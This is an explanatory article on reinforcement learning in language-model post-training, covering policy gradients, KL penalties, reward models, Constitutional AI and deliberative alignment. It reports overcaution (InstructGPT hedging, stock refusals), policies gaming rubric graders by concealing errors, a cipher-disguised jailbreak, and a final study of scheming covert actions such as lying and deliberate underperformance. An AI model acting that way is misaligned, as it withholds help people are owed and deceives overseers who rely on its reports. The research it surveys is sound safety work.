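# Reinforcement learning for reasoning and safety in language models: why it is the default, how it fails and what could replace it

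## Post-training and the reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that well-rated actions become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, apply it after a model has learned to produce text. They use it to help models solve harder problems in mathematics and programming, and to make them behave acceptably, for instance by declining to help with an attack. A weakness that recurs in most of the research on RL is that training raises the rating, which is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Researchers have therefore looked for other training signals, including example answers, a stronger model's outputs and the model's own confidence.

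The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's ideas, which are older than language models, to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

### What a model can do before reinforcement learning starts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities (500 tokens at 0.99 each give less than 1%), so comparisons between answers usually use ratios.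 The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt, and post-training moves probability from some answers to others.

Pre-training produces the initial distribution. Developers run the model over web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course that accompanies the book, labs usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which they select from a collection 10 to 20 times larger. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, the top bracket on the form.

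A model with only this training is a base model. It has learned grammar, facts and many skills, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's lecture compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

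Post-training is everything developers do after pre-training to shape how a model answers, reasons and behaves. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce example answers. According to Lambert, OpenAI built InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, training a model of human preferences, and then running reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have since grown longer and more varied. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, come from pipelines that train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model.

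### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt from a training set, such as Lambert's example, "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The model in training writes several answers. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy, the rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation, and each complete answer is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the program samples tokens at random. One may add the primes correctly while another leaves out 2.

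A grader now gives each rollout a number, the reward. In this example, the grader can be a few lines of code that extract the final figure from the text and return 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The code does not check the working, so an answer that reaches 77 by faulty steps also gets 1. For a programming task, the grader can run the submitted function against unit tests, which are small checks with known outputs, and give a reward only if all of them pass. No such check exists for a request to explain opportunity cost, so developers often use a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The training algorithm uses only the grader's output, so anything that turns an answer into a number can be the grader, including a program with no gradient.

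The last step changes the parameters. In its simplest form, which Lambert derives at length, the update is

Δθ ∝ (r − b) · ∇θ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the rollout, π(y | x) for the policy's probability of producing that rollout, and r for its reward. The gradient term ∇θ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the rollout more probable. The factor in front sets whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The baseline b, commonly an average reward, turns the raw score into a comparison. Suppose one of four rollouts reaches 77. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct rollout gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the correct rollout more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing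 from that prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for reasoning models, builds on this comparison within a group.

Then the loop starts again with the changed model. Learning from the current model's own rollouts is called on-policy learning. The derivation of the update assumes it, but real systems only approximate it. A hard reasoning problem can take 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer, and waiting for the slowest rollout would leave most of the chips idle. Developers therefore generate rollouts on some machines while they update the model on others, and accept rollouts from a slightly older version of the model. Many algorithms reweight these rollouts to correct for the mismatch.

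### One score for a whole answer

Textbook reinforcement learning deals with chains of decisions. A thermostat that switches on a heater changes the temperature it will face a minute later, and the learner has to weigh reward now against reward later. Very little of this applies when a language model answers a single prompt. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) does describe the problem as a chain, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. But each action only adds a token to the text, and the reward arrives once, at the end.

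When a language model receives a single reward for its whole answer, the training problem is close to a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler sees some information, pulls one of many arms and collects one payout, which ends the round. Here the prompt is the information, the complete answer is the arm and the reward is the payout. Developers almost never discount later rewards in this setting because there is only one reward.

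In the update above, log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, so this simplification gives every token in the rollout the same weight. If a solution contains a mistake but corrects it and still reaches 77, the update reinforces the mistake along with everything else. This tends to even out only over many rollouts, as mistakes appear more often in answers that fail. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains another network to estimate how promising the text is at each token, which assigns credit more precisely but requires running another large model. The bandit picture also fits agents less well, because a model that runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next step is affected by the consequences of its earlier choices, much as the thermostat is.

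### Copying answers and scoring them

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same network and the same kind of parameter updates, but the answers come from outside. For each prompt x the developer supplies an answer, and training minimises

L(θ) = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the supplied answer and the sum runs over all its tokens. The model thus receives a target at every position. Reinforcement learning supplies no target. It tells the model how good its own attempt was, and a low reward carries no hint of what a better answer would look like. On the other hand, nobody has to write that better answer, and the model also learns from its failures, which fine-tuning on good examples never shows it.

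Because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, it has nothing to reinforce if none of them succeed. Clay and colleagues measured this effect by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation, with a reward of 1 if it appeared and 0 if not (plus a penalty for rambling). They compared models that differed in how often they produced the quotation beforehand. Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%, while Qwen3-8B never produced it before or after training. When the researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on a set of examples that included the quotation, Qwen3-8B produced it 43% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that to 100%.

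Reciting a quotation is an artificial task, but the same group found a similar pattern on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With the all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially solved the problem in 4% of samples reached only 10%. A similar starting rate had been enough for the quotation, so the rate needed for training to succeed varies between tasks. When the grader also gave partial credit for intermediate steps, the same model reached 92%. The barrier therefore comes from rewarding only complete success, and a more informative grader can lower it. Such a grader is much easier to build for a single problem with a known solution than for a whole training set.

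### The objective and its optimum

The update describes a single step. Over a whole run, the usual aim is to find the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is an average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy π writes to them, so E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward. π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's:

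KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

with the average again over answers from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the policy often writes answers that are improbable under the reference model. Developers estimate it by scoring the policy's own rollouts with both models and subtracting. The coefficient β, a positive number that the developer picks, sets the price of moving away. A large β holds the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

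*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the KL penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Giving any probability to a lower-scoring answer, however good, would lower the expected reward. This collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, yet few people would want a model that produces the same story whenever someone asks for one.

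With the penalty, the best policy has an exact form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the logarithm of the formula, solving for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) for a given prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

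The optimal policy depends strongly on β. Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the better one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The constant Z(x) cancels in the ratio, so at the optimum the odds in favour of the better answer are exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, which gives the better answer 88% of the probability. With β = 0.1, they are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

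The optimum at β = 0.5 still gives the worse answer 12% probability because reducing it further would raise the divergence penalty more than the expected reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, leaving the policy at an even split yields an objective of 0.50. Always giving the better answer yields a reward of 1 but a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, so the objective is 0.65. Giving the better answer 88% of the time yields 0.72.

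The starting probabilities matter as much as the reward, because the formula multiplies them:

| β | Better answer starts at 50% | Better answer starts at 1% | Better answer starts at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 6.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 0% |

The last column is an idealised version of the film quotation, since no reward can raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

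The formula gives the optimal policy, but an actual run may stop well short of it or drift elsewhere. Many current runs also drop the penalty, although most training on human preferences still used one in 2026, according to the chapter on regularisation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists recent recipes for reasoning and tool use that set β to zero, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In work on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer's command line, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and left it out. Lambert's explanation is that a program checking answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the policy needs less constraint. The closed-form optimum does not apply to runs without the penalty. In these runs, the model stays near its starting point mainly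 because it learns from its own samples, which favours solutions close to what it already does.

### Better reasoning and safer behaviour

Developers use this loop to train models for reasoning and for safety and helpfulness. In reasoning tasks, the grader checks whether the final answer is right. A program can often do this, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For safety and helpfulness, the grader has to imitate human judgement about whether the model should have answered at all and whether people would approve of how it did. When the grader is a reward model fitted to people's choices, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLVR and RLHF have the same penalised objective and differ only in the source of r.

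Reasoning training and safety training change the same parameters, and developers expect some benefit to carry over between them. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI says this reasoning helps the models follow its safety policies. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it reports better alignment than in GPT-5.6 Sol and points to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of rollouts, so by its own account reinforcement learning was only part of the improvement.

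## Why developers chose reinforcement learning over imitation

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler because it needs no grader or rollouts, but developers added reinforcement learning for four main reasons. People can often judge an answer more easily than they can write one. The score can come from any process, even one with no gradient. The model trains on its own attempts, including the failures. It may also outperform whoever would have written the examples. All four reasons have limits, and most recipes use reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, not in place of it.

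### Judging an answer and writing one

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, where good examples can be hard to produce. A person would struggle to steer a jointed robot through a backflip, but can easily pick which of two short clips looks more like one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and co-workers fitted a reward model to such choices. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to backflip. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage.

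In some language tasks, too, checking an answer takes less time than writing one. A program can instantly compare an answer to a competition problem with the known result, while an expert needs time to write a worked solution. On other tasks the difference is small or absent. Someone who can judge a one-line factual answer could usually have written it, and finding a subtle fault in a long program can take as long as writing the program.

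Human judgements are also noisy, and models trained on them can pick up the judges' habits. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The team had also told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge on simple questions. For example, when a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

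### What InstructGPT added to imitation

InstructGPT extended RLHF from games and text summaries to general requests from OpenAI's customers. Forty contractors wrote example answers, then ranked the outputs of several models on about 33,000 prompts to provide training data for the reward model.

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of a few people.

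These figures are weak evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, because GPT-3 had no post-training at all. From worst to best, raters ranked plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a well-crafted prompt, the supervised model and the model with reinforcement learning, so imitation accounted for part of the gain. The more relevant comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT beat 73.4% of the time. Even this comparison does not show which method makes better use of human labour, because the reinforcement learning stage also used all the extra rankings. A fair test would compare InstructGPT with a supervised model trained on the additional examples contractors could have written in the hours they spent ranking.

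The safety results were less clear. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. The supervised model was the least toxic, but raters also liked its answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be producing very short or degenerate text.

### Scores without gradients

Neural networks usually learn from a loss that engineers can differentiate, meaning that they can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter it. A person's opinion or the result of a unit test has no such derivative. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, list the ability to use this kind of feedback among the method's main attractions. It follows from a short calculation. For one prompt x, the gradient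 of the expected reward is

∇E[r(x, y)] = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The second step uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π. The reward for a given answer does not depend on the model's parameters, so it appears only as a multiplier and nobody has to differentiate it. The judge can even be another language model, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or one that consults written safety rules, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

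Developers can't sum over every possible answer, so they estimate the average score from a limited number of rollouts, which makes the estimate noisy. This reason also doesn't favor reinforcement learning alone, because a developer can use the same score without a policy gradient by sampling many answers, keeping those that pass the test and fine-tuning on them. The argument counts against relying on a fixed set of human-written examples, but supervised fine-tuning can still be part of the alternative.

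### Learning from the model's own attempts

During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a correct example. In use, it continues from its own text. A mistake in that text may put it in a situation that no example covered, which can lead to more mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that if an imitator errs with a small fixed probability at each step of the demonstrator's path, its total number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the mistakes.

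This is a worst case, and language models may escape it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that when imitation uses the logarithmic loss, as supervised fine-tuning does, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. A single reward of 0 or 1 meets the first condition. It is harder to know whether a given model meets the second, particularly a small model that imitates experts.

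Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on the kind of text it will produce in use, including its mistakes. But the film-quotation experiment showed that this does not help a model that never succeeds.

### Outperforming the demonstrators

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model reproduces its demonstrators exactly, including their weak answers. Reinforcement learning instead makes any answer that scores above the baseline more likely, even if no person has written one like it.

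A model trained to imitate people can still sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. When it almost always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1500, because the players' blunders averaged out. This works when different people make different mistakes, but it helps less with a problem that none of them can solve.

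Reasoning models provided evidence that reinforcement learning could go much further. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME math competition, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from the data.

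The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner test in January 2025. Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes its R1-Zero as pure reinforcement learning on a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The version *Nature* published that September gives the same starting figure but a final one of 77.9%, after 10,400 training steps. A majority vote over many answers raised the score to 86.7%.

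DeepSeek had deliberately skipped the supervised stage because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model explored. R1-Zero shows that a base model can get much better at mathematics without anyone writing reasoning examples for its post-training. Its reasoning may still have come partly from the base model's training data, which included a great deal of human mathematics and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. There was also no matching run with supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how far imitation would have got.

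R1-Zero's answers were also unpleasant to read and mixed languages. So when DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released for general use, it first fine-tuned on a small set of readable solutions and then started reinforcement learning.

Imitation can also produce a strong reasoner when a good teacher model already exists. Lambert cites OpenThinker3-7B, which reached strong results through supervised fine-tuning alone. Its 1.2 million training examples contained reasoning generated by QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek likewise improved smaller models' reasoning by training them on R1's answers. Reinforcement learning thus matters most for the most capable models, because their developers have no better model to copy.

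According to Lambert, several sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards. Better tools made training runs more stable, and mathematics and code provided clear rewards.

### Generalisation and forgetting

In 2025 researchers began to compare imitation and reinforcement learning directly. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model could cope when the rules of a task changed. In one task, it had to combine four playing cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images. The team first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from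 Meta, with supervised fine-tuning so that it would follow instructions. They then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

| Task with changed rules | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

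The navigation figures count single steps, not whole routes. Supervised fine-tuning badly hurt performance, most of all in text navigation, where the model kept using the old kind of direction. The gains from reinforcement learning were modest by comparison, and the model still failed 85% of the card problems under the new rules. When the team left out the initial supervised stage, reinforcement learning failed because the model did not follow instructions well enough to earn rewards.

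Whether supervised fine-tuning leads to memorisation turned out to depend on the examples. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, returned to the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They found that much of the failure came from training with one fixed set of instructions, which lets a model ignore the instructions. Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on both tasks when the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning may still be the safer choice for a developer who cannot foresee how the rules will change.

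Models can also lose earlier abilities while they learn something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They ran each method with many settings and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained by imitation, even without a KL penalty.

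They argue that this happens because a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one close to what the model already does. They measured the distance as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on prompts from the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

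A further comparison tested whether reinforcement learning reduces forgetting because the model learns from its own answers or because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. A model trained only on its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on both good and bad answers from an outside source forgot about as much as with supervised fine-tuning. Learning from mistakes may help in other ways, but it does not explain the reduced forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also credited on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained, and found that data from a slightly outdated version of the model can provide much of the benefit. A developer could therefore get some of the benefit from supervised fine-tuning by regularly replacing the examples with fresh answers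 from the model.

But reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a model keeps its old skills. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the original, cut the reward substantially and never fully restored two of the reading scores. This suggests that distance from the original model was not the only cause. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates worked better, though some losses remained.

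### What laboratories disclose about their current models

Company documents from 2026 confirm that reinforcement learning is part of frontier training, but they do not show how much of the result it explains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's reasoning to reinforcement learning, as OpenAI also did for GPT-5.6. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning, pre-training and alignment among the areas where the company had made "big bets".

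Anthropic describes its training more vaguely, and its safety tests are more informative. The introduction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions only "post-training and fine-tuning". A later review of the training data covers reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and operating a computer through its screen, and on tasks related to alignment and to being helpful, honest and harmless. In February, Anthropic had named reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among its methods for Claude Opus 4.6. The company thus uses reinforcement learning for both skills and behaviour. Anthropic does not compare it with the other stages of training, so the claim that it is the main source of Claude's good behaviour would be an inference.

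Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, also states that the model's training included reinforcement learning, and lists instruction examples and human preferences among the post-training data. Developers of open models often publish the order of the training stages. Lambert lists the stages for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR in several environments, then RLHF, and the stages for Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking, from April 2026, as supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

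None of these accounts gives the share of computing power that goes to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek published figures for R1 in 2025. Its reasoning training, including R1-Zero, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million or so used for DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. That fits the AI researcher Yann LeCun's 2016 comparison of learning from unlabelled data to a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. Lambert thinks agent training may already take more computing power than this comparison suggests.

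## Choosing a reward for helpful and safe behaviour

No program can reliably decide whether an answer was tactful or a refusal was warranted, so a developer training this behaviour has to choose whose judgement the reward will imitate and how to turn that judgement into a number. People can compare answers, or a language model can compare them using written principles. The developer can also write explicit rules, or give a judging model the company's full safety policy. Many training recipes mix these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward that weighs whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them.

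### Fitting a reward model to human choices

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

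Developers fit a reward model by inferring scores from raters' choices. They usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the model gives 0.2 to the answer a rater chose and 0.6 to the one she rejected. The predicted probability of her choice is σ(−0.4), about 40%, and the loss is 0.91. The update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other. Once the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If 73% of raters consistently prefer one answer in a pair, the best fit is a gap of about 1 between the scores.

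Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this loss determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. When the update compares answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels and does no harm.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, because one ranking gives many pairs to train on (36 for nine answers). When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. It then scored the policy's answers without further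 human labels.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority like this into near-unanimity. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the optimum of the penalised objective keeps the raters' 73–27 split when β is 1. With a small β such as 0.1, the model almost never gives the answer the minority preferred, even if that minority had good reasons. Instructions to raters matter too. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

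Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, are less accurate on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels or formats. Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict, usually did better in direct comparisons on reasoning tasks, but they are slower and cost more to run. Accuracy on held-out comparisons may also be a poor predictor of how well a reward model works in training.

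### AI comparisons guided by written principles

Human comparisons take time to collect, and a developer who changes the policy on harmful requests may have to collect them again. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with judgements from a language model guided by 16 short principles. They kept human labels for helpfulness.

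The first stage is supervised. The researchers gave an assistant trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant complied. They then asked it to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer without the harmful content. They collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of which a language model had written. They then fine-tuned a base model on these revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

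The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose between them according to a principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The team used the probabilities this judge assigned to the two answers as labels, so the labels recorded how close each choice was. They fitted a reward model to these labels and to 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the policy against it as in RLHF. They also tried letting the judge reason before choosing, but this pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. They had to clamp them to between 40% and 60% to stop the policy from learning extreme answers.

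Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave stock refusals because crowdworkers had rewarded them. But crowdworkers in the new tests were now told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer when both were equally harmless, and the human-feedback model had been trained on data collected without that rule. Some of the advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from the AI labels.

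With too much training, the constitutional model became harsh or added stock reassurance, such as telling someone who had asked a racist question that they were valued. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as high-noise and low-bias, and AI feedback as the opposite. Random mistakes by human raters tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a flaw in an AI judge or its principles affects every label in the same direction. For example, judges can favour their own writing, or favour an answer because of its position in the list (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). A developer can reduce the position effect by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed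 the second time. Self-preference is harder to remove when the judge and the policy come from the same family of models.

### Rules and rubrics

Under a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", the judge must decide what counts as harm and how much it matters. A rubric settles more of this in advance. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A rubric might give 2 points for naming the dangerous combinations and 1 for explaining what to do after exposure, then take off 1 for lecturing and 5 for instructions on producing gas deliberately. A judging model marks each item and a program adds up the points. An answer that names the combinations and explains what to do after exposure, but also lectures the user, gets 2 points.

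The rubric scores each answer directly, so the developer does not need to fit a reward model to comparisons and can see on which items an answer lost points. Ordinary code can check some items, such as a length limit or a required format. Pan and colleagues describe hand-written rules as easy to interpret but sparse, since most of an answer's content receives no feedback. Some learned reward models are also partly transparent because they score factual accuracy, style and creativity separately.

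A rubric can miss faults that its writer did not foresee. In the example, an answer could bury the important warning among twenty irrelevant ones and lose no points. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) include rubric graders among the evaluators that a policy can learn to exploit, for instance by concealing its errors (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*). In their account, every reward compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into a single number. Very different answers can then get the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. A longer rubric reduces the compression but cannot eliminate it, and the designer still has to decide how many points for thoroughness offset the penalty for lecturing the user.

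### Judging against a safety specification

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, written standards shape the labels, but the model being trained has to infer those standards from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the standards and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models, including o1.

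The supervised stage starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Developers put the relevant part of the safety policy into the prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer. A judging model, given the same policy, filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it has to learn to recall the rules. In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores new rollouts against the policy, and training reinforces those with high scores. Neither stage needs people to write answers or chains of thought.

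In one of OpenAI's examples, a user disguised a question about avoiding the police with a letter-substitution code. o1 decoded it in its chain of thought, recognised the trick, compared the request with the policy and refused. On the company's benchmarks, o1 resisted such attacks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the method contributed. Other researchers have used a strong reasoning model to write training examples for a weaker one. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), larger teacher models produced fewer harmful responses to the training prompts.

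In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, applied the method to scheming, in which a model pursues a goal that it conceals from its developers. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* describes the experiment. The researchers did not think the models were capable of full-blown schemes, so they counted covert actions such as lying, withholding information, and deliberately breaking rules or underperforming. Their specification prohibited covert actions and required the model to be open about problems. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then tested them in more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

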